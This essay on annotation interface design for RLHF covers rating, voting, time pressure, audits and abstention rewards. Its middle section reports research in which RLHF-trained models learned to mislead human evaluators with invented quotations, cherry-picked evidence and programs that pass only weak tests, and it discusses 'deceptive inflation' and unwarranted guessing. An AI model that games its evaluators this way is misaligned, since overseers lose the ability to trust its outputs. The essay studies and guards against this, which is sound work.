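A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is correct. Suppose an annotator compares Answer A, which contains the false 50-year figure, with an Answer C that repeats this error and also wrongly dates the World's Fair to 1899. An annotator who checks everything will rightly choose A, and the training data will record a win for A, just as it would if A had no errors.

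Comparisons can teach a reward model which of two answers is better, but they don't show how often the model that wrote the answers makes mistakes. A developer could collect 10,000 careful comparisons and still not know whether 5% or 50% of the winning answers contained a false claim. Finding out requires an absolute rating of each answer, or at least of the winner.

Nakano and colleagues' minimal instructions for WebGPT included a five-level rating, from "very bad" to "very good", for cases where only one answer appeared on the screen. "Very bad" meant worse than no answer, for example because it was very misleading, and "bad" meant about as helpful as no answer. Fixed reference points like these should reduce the differences between strict and lenient annotators. Annotators could also give this rating after a comparison, to show whether the winning answer is better than no answer.

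Another option is to rate first and compare afterwards. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, used this order for the AI search feature of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. The annotators' screen shows the question, the candidate answers, the posts and pages the system retrieved, and the model's analysis of what the user wanted. Annotators first score each answer separately for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the answers side by side.

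Two groups of annotators score the answers, one without seeing the automatic evaluator's reasoning and the other with access to its reasoning and citations. Senior experts settle disagreements between the groups. This guards against annotators simply following the AI, and the team can use the disagreements to find unclear rules.

The RedNote team keeps the basic requirements separate in training too. It multiplies a score for basic requirements, B, by a score for usefulness, U:

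$$R = B \times U, \qquad B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of basic requirements and each *s* is a score from 0 to 1. Suppose there are three requirements, and an answer scores 0 for facts and 1 for the other two. B is then about 0.21, so even with a usefulness of 0.9, the answer's reward is only 0.19. A plainer answer that meets every requirement and has a usefulness of 0.5 gets a higher reward of 0.5.

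But the RedNote team lists nine basic requirements. If all nine count equally and an answer scores 0 on just one, B is about 0.60. The false but useful answer then scores 0.54 and beats the plain one. A developer who wants factual errors to decide the result should therefore keep the list short or give accuracy its own multiplier.

The researchers tested the finished system but did not test whether rating first makes people's comparisons more accurate. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that it might, because overall scores tracked errors more closely when annotators had also marked the errors.

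### When a new screen doesn't help

*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports that annotators agreed less on a new screen designed with annotators' help than on the old one. Six trained annotators at Google had spent six months choosing the best of five summaries on a standard screen. The new screen had more readable text and let them click a word to highlight it everywhere in the article and the summaries. It also asked them to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked. They took longer with the new screen, and the average kappa for their choice of best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

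The highlighting may not have caused the low agreement, because the task changed at the same time and the annotators were new to the screen. Kappa rose to 0.52 over their last 100 annotations. A developer who tests a new screen for only a day might therefore reject one that would work well after annotators had used it for a month.

All six annotators praised the highlighting tool, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 of the 1,836 words marked in total. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people who depend on a company for work may feel they have to praise its tools. Usage logs are therefore better evidence than a questionnaire. The logs also showed that agreement was related to how often annotators changed their top choice, so a developer could use these changes to find difficult pairs without asking annotators another question.

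Simple faults can matter as much as major design choices. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched 20 people judge the honesty and comprehensibility of model answers. Many never found the definitions of the criteria, which appeared only when they held the pointer over a small icon. Clicking the icon sent people back to the top of the page. They also had to scroll to reread the text they were rating.

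The researchers then redesigned one of the screens. They put the instructions on an introductory page, kept the source and the answer visible side by side, and made the definitions open with a click. Of the five new people who tested it, three used the definitions without help, but two still had trouble finding them. The new group took an average of 16 minutes longer than the five people who had used the old version, mostly because they wrote more about their reasons. They chose the middle rating 33 times, compared with 59 on the old screen.

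Consistency between raters rose only from 0.965 to 0.975. With five people in each group, that difference is too small to mean much, and the confidence limits printed for both figures (−0.18 to 0.26) contain neither of them. The study is more useful as a list of faults to look for than as proof that fixing them makes labels more accurate. Shi and colleagues' DxHF screen added only 18 seconds per comparison.

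### What the same hours can buy

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, make a good case for fast comparisons, but they left out factual correctness because judging it would have required a close comparison with the sources. They had 420 crowdworkers compare answers of about 250 words, written from search results. Workers took about 25 minutes to judge a set of 15 pairs, answering seven questions per pair on matters such as coverage, coherence and overall quality. The researchers found these comparisons more reliable and cost-effective than ratings of single answers.

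How long that check takes depends on how thorough it is. Jain and colleagues' unaided annotators rated 25.2 sentences an hour in the first round. At that speed, judging two eight-sentence answers would take 38 minutes. In the last round, the average across the groups with and without AI help was 13 an hour, so the same two answers would take 74 minutes. The table compares these speeds with those of other procedures, assuming a wage of $16 an hour and a budget of roughly 3,600 hours, the time WebGPT's annotators spent.

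| Procedure | Minutes per pair | Pairs in 3,600 hours | Wages per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gienapp and colleagues: seven quick questions, none on factual correctness | 1.7 | about 130,000 | $0.44 |
| Lyu and colleagues: quick overall comparison | 3 | 72,000 | $0.80 |
| Nakano and colleagues: comparison with cited sources | 10 | about 21,600 | $2.67 |
| Jain and colleagues, first round: every sentence | 38 | about 5,700 | $10.16 |
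| Jain and colleagues, last round: every sentence | 74 | about 2,900 | $19.69 |

The estimates for judging every sentence are probably somewhat high, because Jain and colleagues' annotators judged separate sentences from many conversations. Someone checking all 16 sentences in a pair could use the same pages for several of them. The WebGPT figure is probably low because it includes partial checks.

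Whether the slower procedures are worth the extra time depends on how often a quick judgement is right. Thirteen quick comparisons fit into the 38 minutes it takes to check one pair. If each were right two-thirds of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But if each were right only 60% of the time, reaching 90% would take around 40 votes, or two hours of work. If most people choose the wrong answer, as they probably would with the Eiffel Tower pair, no number of votes is enough.

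More time doesn't guarantee more accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' study, the bonus made annotators slower but not clearly more accurate overall. Annotators were more accurate in the last round, when they also worked more slowly, but by then they had more practice. Extra time probably helps only if annotators spend it looking at useful evidence.

### Why extra votes can't replace checking

Jain and colleagues' results also show how much voting can achieve. In the first round, single annotators were right 75.1% of the time. Suppose that five of them judge a sentence, each has a 75.1% chance of being right, there are only two possible verdicts, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least three of the five are:

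$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.751)^k(0.249)^{5-k} \approx 0.90$$

The actual majority did worse than this, and so did the majorities in two later rounds. The paper gives two figures for the first round, and the higher one is in its appendix.

| Round | Single annotators | Majority if mistakes were unrelated | Actual majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, all sentences | 75.1% | 90% (five votes) | 80.6% or 84.7% |
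| With quoted evidence, uncertain sentences only | 75.1% | 90% (five votes) | 84.5% |
| Last, all sentences, no AI help | 82.7% | 92% (three votes) | 85.8% |

The researchers counted tied votes as "inaccurate", which explains some of the gap. The number of votes per sentence varied, with an average of about 5.5 in the first round. With six votes, this rule would lower the expected accuracy on true sentences to 83% and raise it on false ones to 96%. If four in five sentences were true, overall accuracy would be about 86%. That is still well above 80.6%, but if the appendix has the right number, the remaining gap is only a few points.

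The most likely explanation for the rest is that annotators make mistakes on the same sentences. The results give direct evidence that some sentences were harder for everyone, since the majority vote of unaided annotators was right only 71.3% of the time on the 280 sentences where the AI checker was uncertain.

Majority voting doesn't correct errors that most annotators make. Suppose a fifth of sentences are misleading and only 30% of annotators judge them correctly, while about 86% judge the others correctly. Single annotators are then right 75.1% of the time overall. A majority of five is right about 82% of the time, but a majority of several hundred is right only 80% of the time, because it gets every misleading sentence wrong. If better evidence raised accuracy on the misleading sentences from 30% to 70%, a majority of five would be right about 95% of the time.

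In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, 72 of 100 annotators wrongly thought A was more accurate. One annotator picked at random would choose the wrong answer 72% of the time, and a majority of five would choose it 86% of the time. The developer would also see more agreement and might think the label was more reliable.

Gienapp and colleagues point out that repeating a judgement doesn't help when most annotators can't do the task. They therefore had experts judge a sample and found no sign of this problem, but they didn't ask about factual correctness.

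Annotators may also make the same mistakes because they consult the same chatbot on their own. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that contractors were removed from ChatGPT projects for using AI to complete evaluation tasks.

### Timers and pay

Annotators often don't decide how long to spend on a judgement. Brad Salomons describes doing AI training work that included reviewing a model's output and writing prompts (Salomons, 2026, in *digital boss*). The software timed tasks, could give a task to someone else if Salomons went over the expected time, and used the time spent to calculate performance. Salomons calls strict time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive".

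This is one person's account, and the tasks were not specifically about facts, but other reports describe similar pressures. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, lists time pressure, inadequate training, unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training time among the problems. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news agency story, mentions people labelling material to teach a system to write autopsy reports, in which few people could spot a subtle error.

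A timer is especially harmful to factual judgements because it penalises annotators who look things up. An annotator can judge tone within almost any limit, but searching for the Eiffel Tower's permit might take three minutes or fifteen. If the limit is three minutes, careful annotators will lose some tasks to people who guess. The developer will see faster work and possibly higher agreement between annotators, since people who guess tend to respond to the same surface cues.

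Other projects put less time pressure on annotators. Gooding and colleagues' annotators received a daily rate regardless of how much they completed. Gienapp and colleagues set a minimum time instead of a maximum, rejecting any set of 15 pairs finished in under 10 minutes. A minimum doesn't penalize annotators for taking time to check facts, though it can't ensure that they do.

Nakano and colleagues surveyed their hourly paid contractors and found that the vast majority enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, though a significant minority found it repetitive. The survey covered only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so it left out those who had quit early. The researchers also asked whether people had found any shortcuts. Other developers should ask this too, and promise that honest answers won't affect anyone's pay, because if one annotator admits to a shortcut, others probably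 use it.

### Checking a random share in full

A developer can combine fast and slow judgements. WebGPT made every step compulsory in 10% of comparisons. With a rule like this, a developer can find out how far to trust the quick judgements, provided that they choose the fully checked pairs at random.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers to compare. Quick comparisons at three minutes each would take 50 hours, and checking every sentence would take about 635 hours at Jain and colleagues' first-round speed. If the developer compared all 1,000 pairs quickly and then fully checked 100 of them, the work would take about 114 hours. If the full checks overturned 20 of those 100 quick choices, the rate for the whole set would probably be between 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to tell a serious problem from a minor one.

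Annotators should make the quick choice before they learn that a pair is due for a full check. Otherwise they may take more care with those pairs, and the sample will overstate how reliable the other quick choices are. A different person should do the full check, without seeing the quick choice. The sample must also include pairs on which every annotator agreed, because they may all have missed the same error.

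Repeating a few pairs after several days also makes sense. An annotator whose choices often change may need clearer instructions or may be guessing. Repeats can't replace the full checks, though, because they don't catch consistent mistakes.

The developer can then use the share of overturned choices to decide how to spend money. If full checks overturn 3% of quick choices, the developer can keep collecting quick ones, but if they overturn 30%, collecting more would waste money and the developer should pay for more checking. If most of the overturned choices involve a particular subject, such as dates or medical doses, the developer can require full checks for that subject and keep quick comparisons for everything else.

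## What happens when models are trained on the comparisons

If full checks overturn only 3% of quick choices, the screen is probably good enough for comparing two existing models. It may still be poor for training, because training changes the answers. A model rewarded for whatever annotators approve will drift towards the false answers they don't catch.

Suppose that 200 of a model's 1,000 answers contain a false claim, and annotators catch 180 of them. The measured error rate is 18%, close to the true rate of 20%. Training then reduces the errors that annotators catch from 180 to 20, but the errors they miss triple from 20 to 60, because a convincing false detail earns as much reward as a true one. The measured error rate falls to 2%, while the true rate falls only to 8%. With the same annotators and interface, the false approval rate, which is the share of false answers that annotators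 miss, rises from 10% to 75%.

The model in this invented example improved, so a rising false approval rate doesn't prove that training made a model less accurate. But annotators now overestimate the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points, up from 2. Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, describes a formal version of this problem, "deceptive inflation", in the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). Part of the definition is that people overestimate how well things are going by more than they would with a model that best served their actual preferences.

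The reward model adds mistakes of its own. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes this kind of training as a series of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied one of these approximations. Optimising an imperfect reward model too hard can reduce real performance, but measuring this with human annotators is expensive, so they used a second, fixed reward model instead. Their experiments treat that model's judgements as correct by definition, so they cover mistakes in copying people's judgements but not mistakes in the judgements themselves.

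### An experiment with real annotators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

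The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot had shown that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

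The researchers then recruited 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, for the reading task, and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. All had passed a training phase that screened out careless annotators. Annotators had three minutes to judge an argument, with the passage on the screen, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after its training.

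| Task and reward | Annotators' error rate | False approval rate | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Annotators approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, annotators judged outputs less accurately than chance after training. The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't rise merely because training removed the easy mistakes.

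Lack of effort doesn't explain the results. Annotators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). In each of the three setups, more than 70% of annotators made more errors when judging output written after training.

The annotators' comments show how training changed the model's answers. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or included irrelevant invented evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The model also cherry-picked real passages, the danger Nakano and colleagues saw in cited references. Its programs became harder to read, so annotators relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed them all. One such program passed only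 26.8% of the official tests. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test its annotator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose and false approvals increased much less than they had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem. On the reading task, though, the comparison makes the correctness reward look slightly better than it is. The model got no reward for explaining itself well, so its arguments were generally unconvincing and led annotators to answer "not sure".

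### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the main objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, but think bugs inflated the reported effects.

Their account on ICLR Blogposts describes two serious faults in the reading task. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, and in their check, GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it couldn't identify correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

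They then fixed the setup with the general reward by supplying the full story, switching to a newer model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy barely rose above chance, so access to the story accounts for much of the gain.

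*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. One reader objected that the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary practice, and that other researchers cite it as an example of misleading behaviour arising naturally.

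The critics are right that the reading results can't show how large the effect would be in a well-run project. But they repaired only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers had become more convincing. The programming result holds up better. Its setup cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

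The dispute is useful for interface design because a reward model without access to the evidence can reward only what sounds right. The repaired run still used a reward model trained on people's general preferences, yet accuracy rose once the relevant text was available. This is encouraging for tasks where the user supplies a document, but less so for a question about the Eiffel Tower's permit, where someone has to find the document first.

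### Guessing against admitting ignorance

Even a model with all the text it needs can't answer every question. Suppose a user asks how long the Eiffel Tower was originally meant to stand. One answer confidently gives a number, and the other is "I don't know."

Let p be the probability that the guess is right, and d the probability that annotators catch it if it is false. Assume that they prefer any confident answer they haven't caught. The guess then loses only if it is both false and caught, which happens with probability d(1 − p), so:

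$$P(\text{guess wins}) = 1 - d(1-p)$$

If a guess is false 70% of the time (p = 0.3) and annotators catch 40% of false guesses (d = 0.4), the guess wins 72% of the time. Annotators would have to catch more than about 71% of false guesses for guessing to lose more often than it wins. If the model has at least a 50% chance of being right, even annotators who catch every error will prefer the guess at least half the time.

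These numbers are illustrative. Some annotators appreciate an honest "I don't know", and some will wrongly reject a true guess. Both would lower the guess's win rate. But annotators also tend to trust confident wording, which lowers d.

Exam-style tests create a similar incentive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that when a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or "I don't know", guessing is always the better strategy. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, again argues that scoring models on accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends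 the criticism to reward models. It adds that even WildBench, which gives partial credit for uncertainty, has a rubric that suggests a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor false claims.

Training on human feedback doesn't always make models less truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This fits the formula, because d could easily be high for a famous conspiracy theory and low for the length of a building permit.

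### Schulman's argument about rankings

In a 2023 talk on why ChatGPT makes things up, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that training a model to copy correct answers can teach it to invent facts, The Decoder reported. If the model hasn't learned that the film about Han Solo is called *Solo*, copying that answer teaches it to guess. Reinforcement learning could instead teach it when to express doubt, because the model would try its own answers and lose reward for wrong guesses.

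OpenAI trained its reward model on rankings, which gave it no effective signal of how much more correct the better answer was. Schulman also said that annotators often lack the information to verify a statement, so the training rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

Rankings alone set the wrong penalty for errors, because they show that annotators dislike wrong answers but not how much. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and 95% prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. If "I don't know" scores 0, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the right answer about +3 and the wrong one about −3. A model that maximises this reward will guess whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. That may be fine for film titles but not for medical doses. If the developer wants the model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, the penalty for a wrong answer has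 to be nine times the reward for a right one.

Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) restated Schulman's argument and suggested a reward that is very high for correct answers, fairly low for abstaining and strongly negative for wrong answers. Goldberg warned that this is hard to get right. If a model never says "I don't know", the developer has no abstentions to reward, and if the reward for abstaining is too high, the model may abstain all the time.

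Commenters on the post objected to the claim that reinforcement learning reduces invention. One pointed out that in the InstructGPT results, models trained only to copy human answers made up less than models also trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. These results can't settle the argument about factual questions, because Ouyang and colleagues counted invention only in tasks where the answer should have used supplied text. A different commenter doubted that copying answers teaches invention if training updates the whole model, since the model might learn the new fact instead.

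### Penalising false claims

A developer can set the penalty for a wrong answer directly, much as a claim-by-claim comparison can let each false claim cancel k true ones. If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −k, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

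Annotators who miss errors weaken the penalty, because an uncaught false answer earns 1 like a true one. The average reward for guessing is then:

$$1 - (1+k)\,d(1-p)$$

In the earlier example, where p was 0.3 and d was 0.4, k has to exceed about 2.6 to make guessing unprofitable. But if the model learns to make the kind of mistake that annotators catch only 10% of the time, k has to exceed about 13. A penalty that is large enough for a known detection rate can therefore become too small if training lowers that rate.

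Several experiments suggest that such penalties work when the reward can identify wrong answers reliably. *KARL* (2026) trained models on short factual questions with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else. Accuracy improved, but the models entirely stopped abstaining and gave many false answers. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a two-level reward, which scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer, with a three-level reward that gives 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training method scores several answers to the same question against one another. If every answer in the set is either wrong or "I don't know", the model learns nothing from the two-level reward because all the scores are the same. With the three-level reward, it learns to prefer "I don't know".

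*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Carefully training models on examples of abstention beforehand could also help them recognise when to abstain, which partly addresses Goldberg's worry about models that never abstain.

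For longer answers, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward of 1 if evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise. By itself, this rule would encourage a model to say very little. The method therefore adds a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from how it answered before training:

$$\text{objective} = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})}$$

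Here r is the reward, each π is the probability that the model gives that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* calls this penalty the main practical way to avoid training too hard on a reward model.

A KL penalty limits how far training moves the model but can't correct the direction. If annotators prefer the guess to "I don't know" 72% of the time, the reward model scores the guess about 0.94 points higher. If the model originally guessed half the time, the training objective is maximised when it guesses 72% of the time with a penalty weight of β = 1, or 87% with β = 0.5. Only a reward that favours "I don't know" would make guessing less common.

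The labels in the penalty experiments came from known answers or an automatic check against evidence, so the results don't show how well a penalty would work with labels from hurried annotators. To use a penalty with human labels, a developer needs each answer rated on its own as right, wrong or declined.

### Comparing the newest model's answers

A reward model trained on comparisons of older answers may score very inaccurately the kinds of answer that the language model has since learned to write. Collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers is a sensible remedy. Bai and colleagues updated their models with new human feedback about once a week.

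Fresh comparisons help much more with errors that annotators notice than with errors they miss. If a model has learned to write long lists of irrelevant facts because its reward model scores them highly, annotators will probably notice and choose the other answer. But in Wen and colleagues' reading task, annotators judged the newest model's outputs and still approved 65–70% of the wrong ones. Another reward model trained on those judgments would have learned to score such wrong answers highly too.

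New data may therefore need a more carefully designed interface than the old data did. A developer could start each round by having annotators judge a small set of new answers that already have gold labels. If the annotators miss more errors than they did in the previous round, the developer should improve the evidence shown to them or allow more time before collecting thousands of comparisons.

### Slow audits

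A developer needs checks that don't depend on the annotation interface to notice when answers are winning more approval without becoming more accurate. Experts could fully check a random sample of answers from before and after each round of training. If annotators' approval rises by ten points while the experts find no improvement, the developer should stop training on that reward.

The sample doesn't have to be huge. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions in their study, and with that many answers the standard error of a percentage is at most about 3 points. Jain and colleagues' annotators, working at their first-round speed, would take about 80 hours to check 250 answers of eight sentences each. Experts would probably take longer and cost more per hour, but they would check far fewer answers than the annotators do.

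Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled just as annotators can. Auditors should therefore look up the facts before they read the model's argument, and they shouldn't rely only on the sources it cites. The developer also has to keep some audited questions out of training. If every audit result goes back into the reward, the model can learn to satisfy the auditors without being correct, and the developer will have no independent audit results to detect this.

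### Training the same model on labels from two screens

Wen and colleagues asked people only whether an output was correct, and they suggest studying whether more detailed feedback would be harder for models to exploit. Wu and colleagues got fewer factual errors from detailed feedback than from preferences, but they changed both what annotators marked and how the reward was used in training. An experiment to measure the effect of the interface alone would need to keep everything else the same.

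A researcher could randomly assign annotators to compare the same answer pairs on either a plain screen or one that shows evidence. The researcher would then train a reward model of the same design on each set of comparisons, and use each reward model to train a separate copy of one language model with the same settings. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

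Giving both groups of annotators the same number of hours would test which screen makes better use of their time. In 1,800 hours, annotators would make about 36,000 quick comparisons at the speed of Lyu and colleagues' annotators, or about 10,800 with evidence at the speed of WebGPT's. A third copy of the model, trained on only 10,800 of the quick comparisons, would show whether any difference came from the quality of the labels or their number.

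Fact-checkers who don't know which model wrote which answer would then count the true and false claims in answers to new questions. They would also record how often each model's answer was "I don't know." Distinguishing a 20% error rate from a 15% one takes about 900 answers per model, or roughly 285 hours of checking per model at Jain and colleagues' first-round speed. New annotators would then judge a sample of the false answers on both screens. If the model trained on comparisons from the plain screen made fewer errors than before, but people accepted its false answers more often on both screens, then training would have made the model more accurate and its remaining mistakes harder to find.
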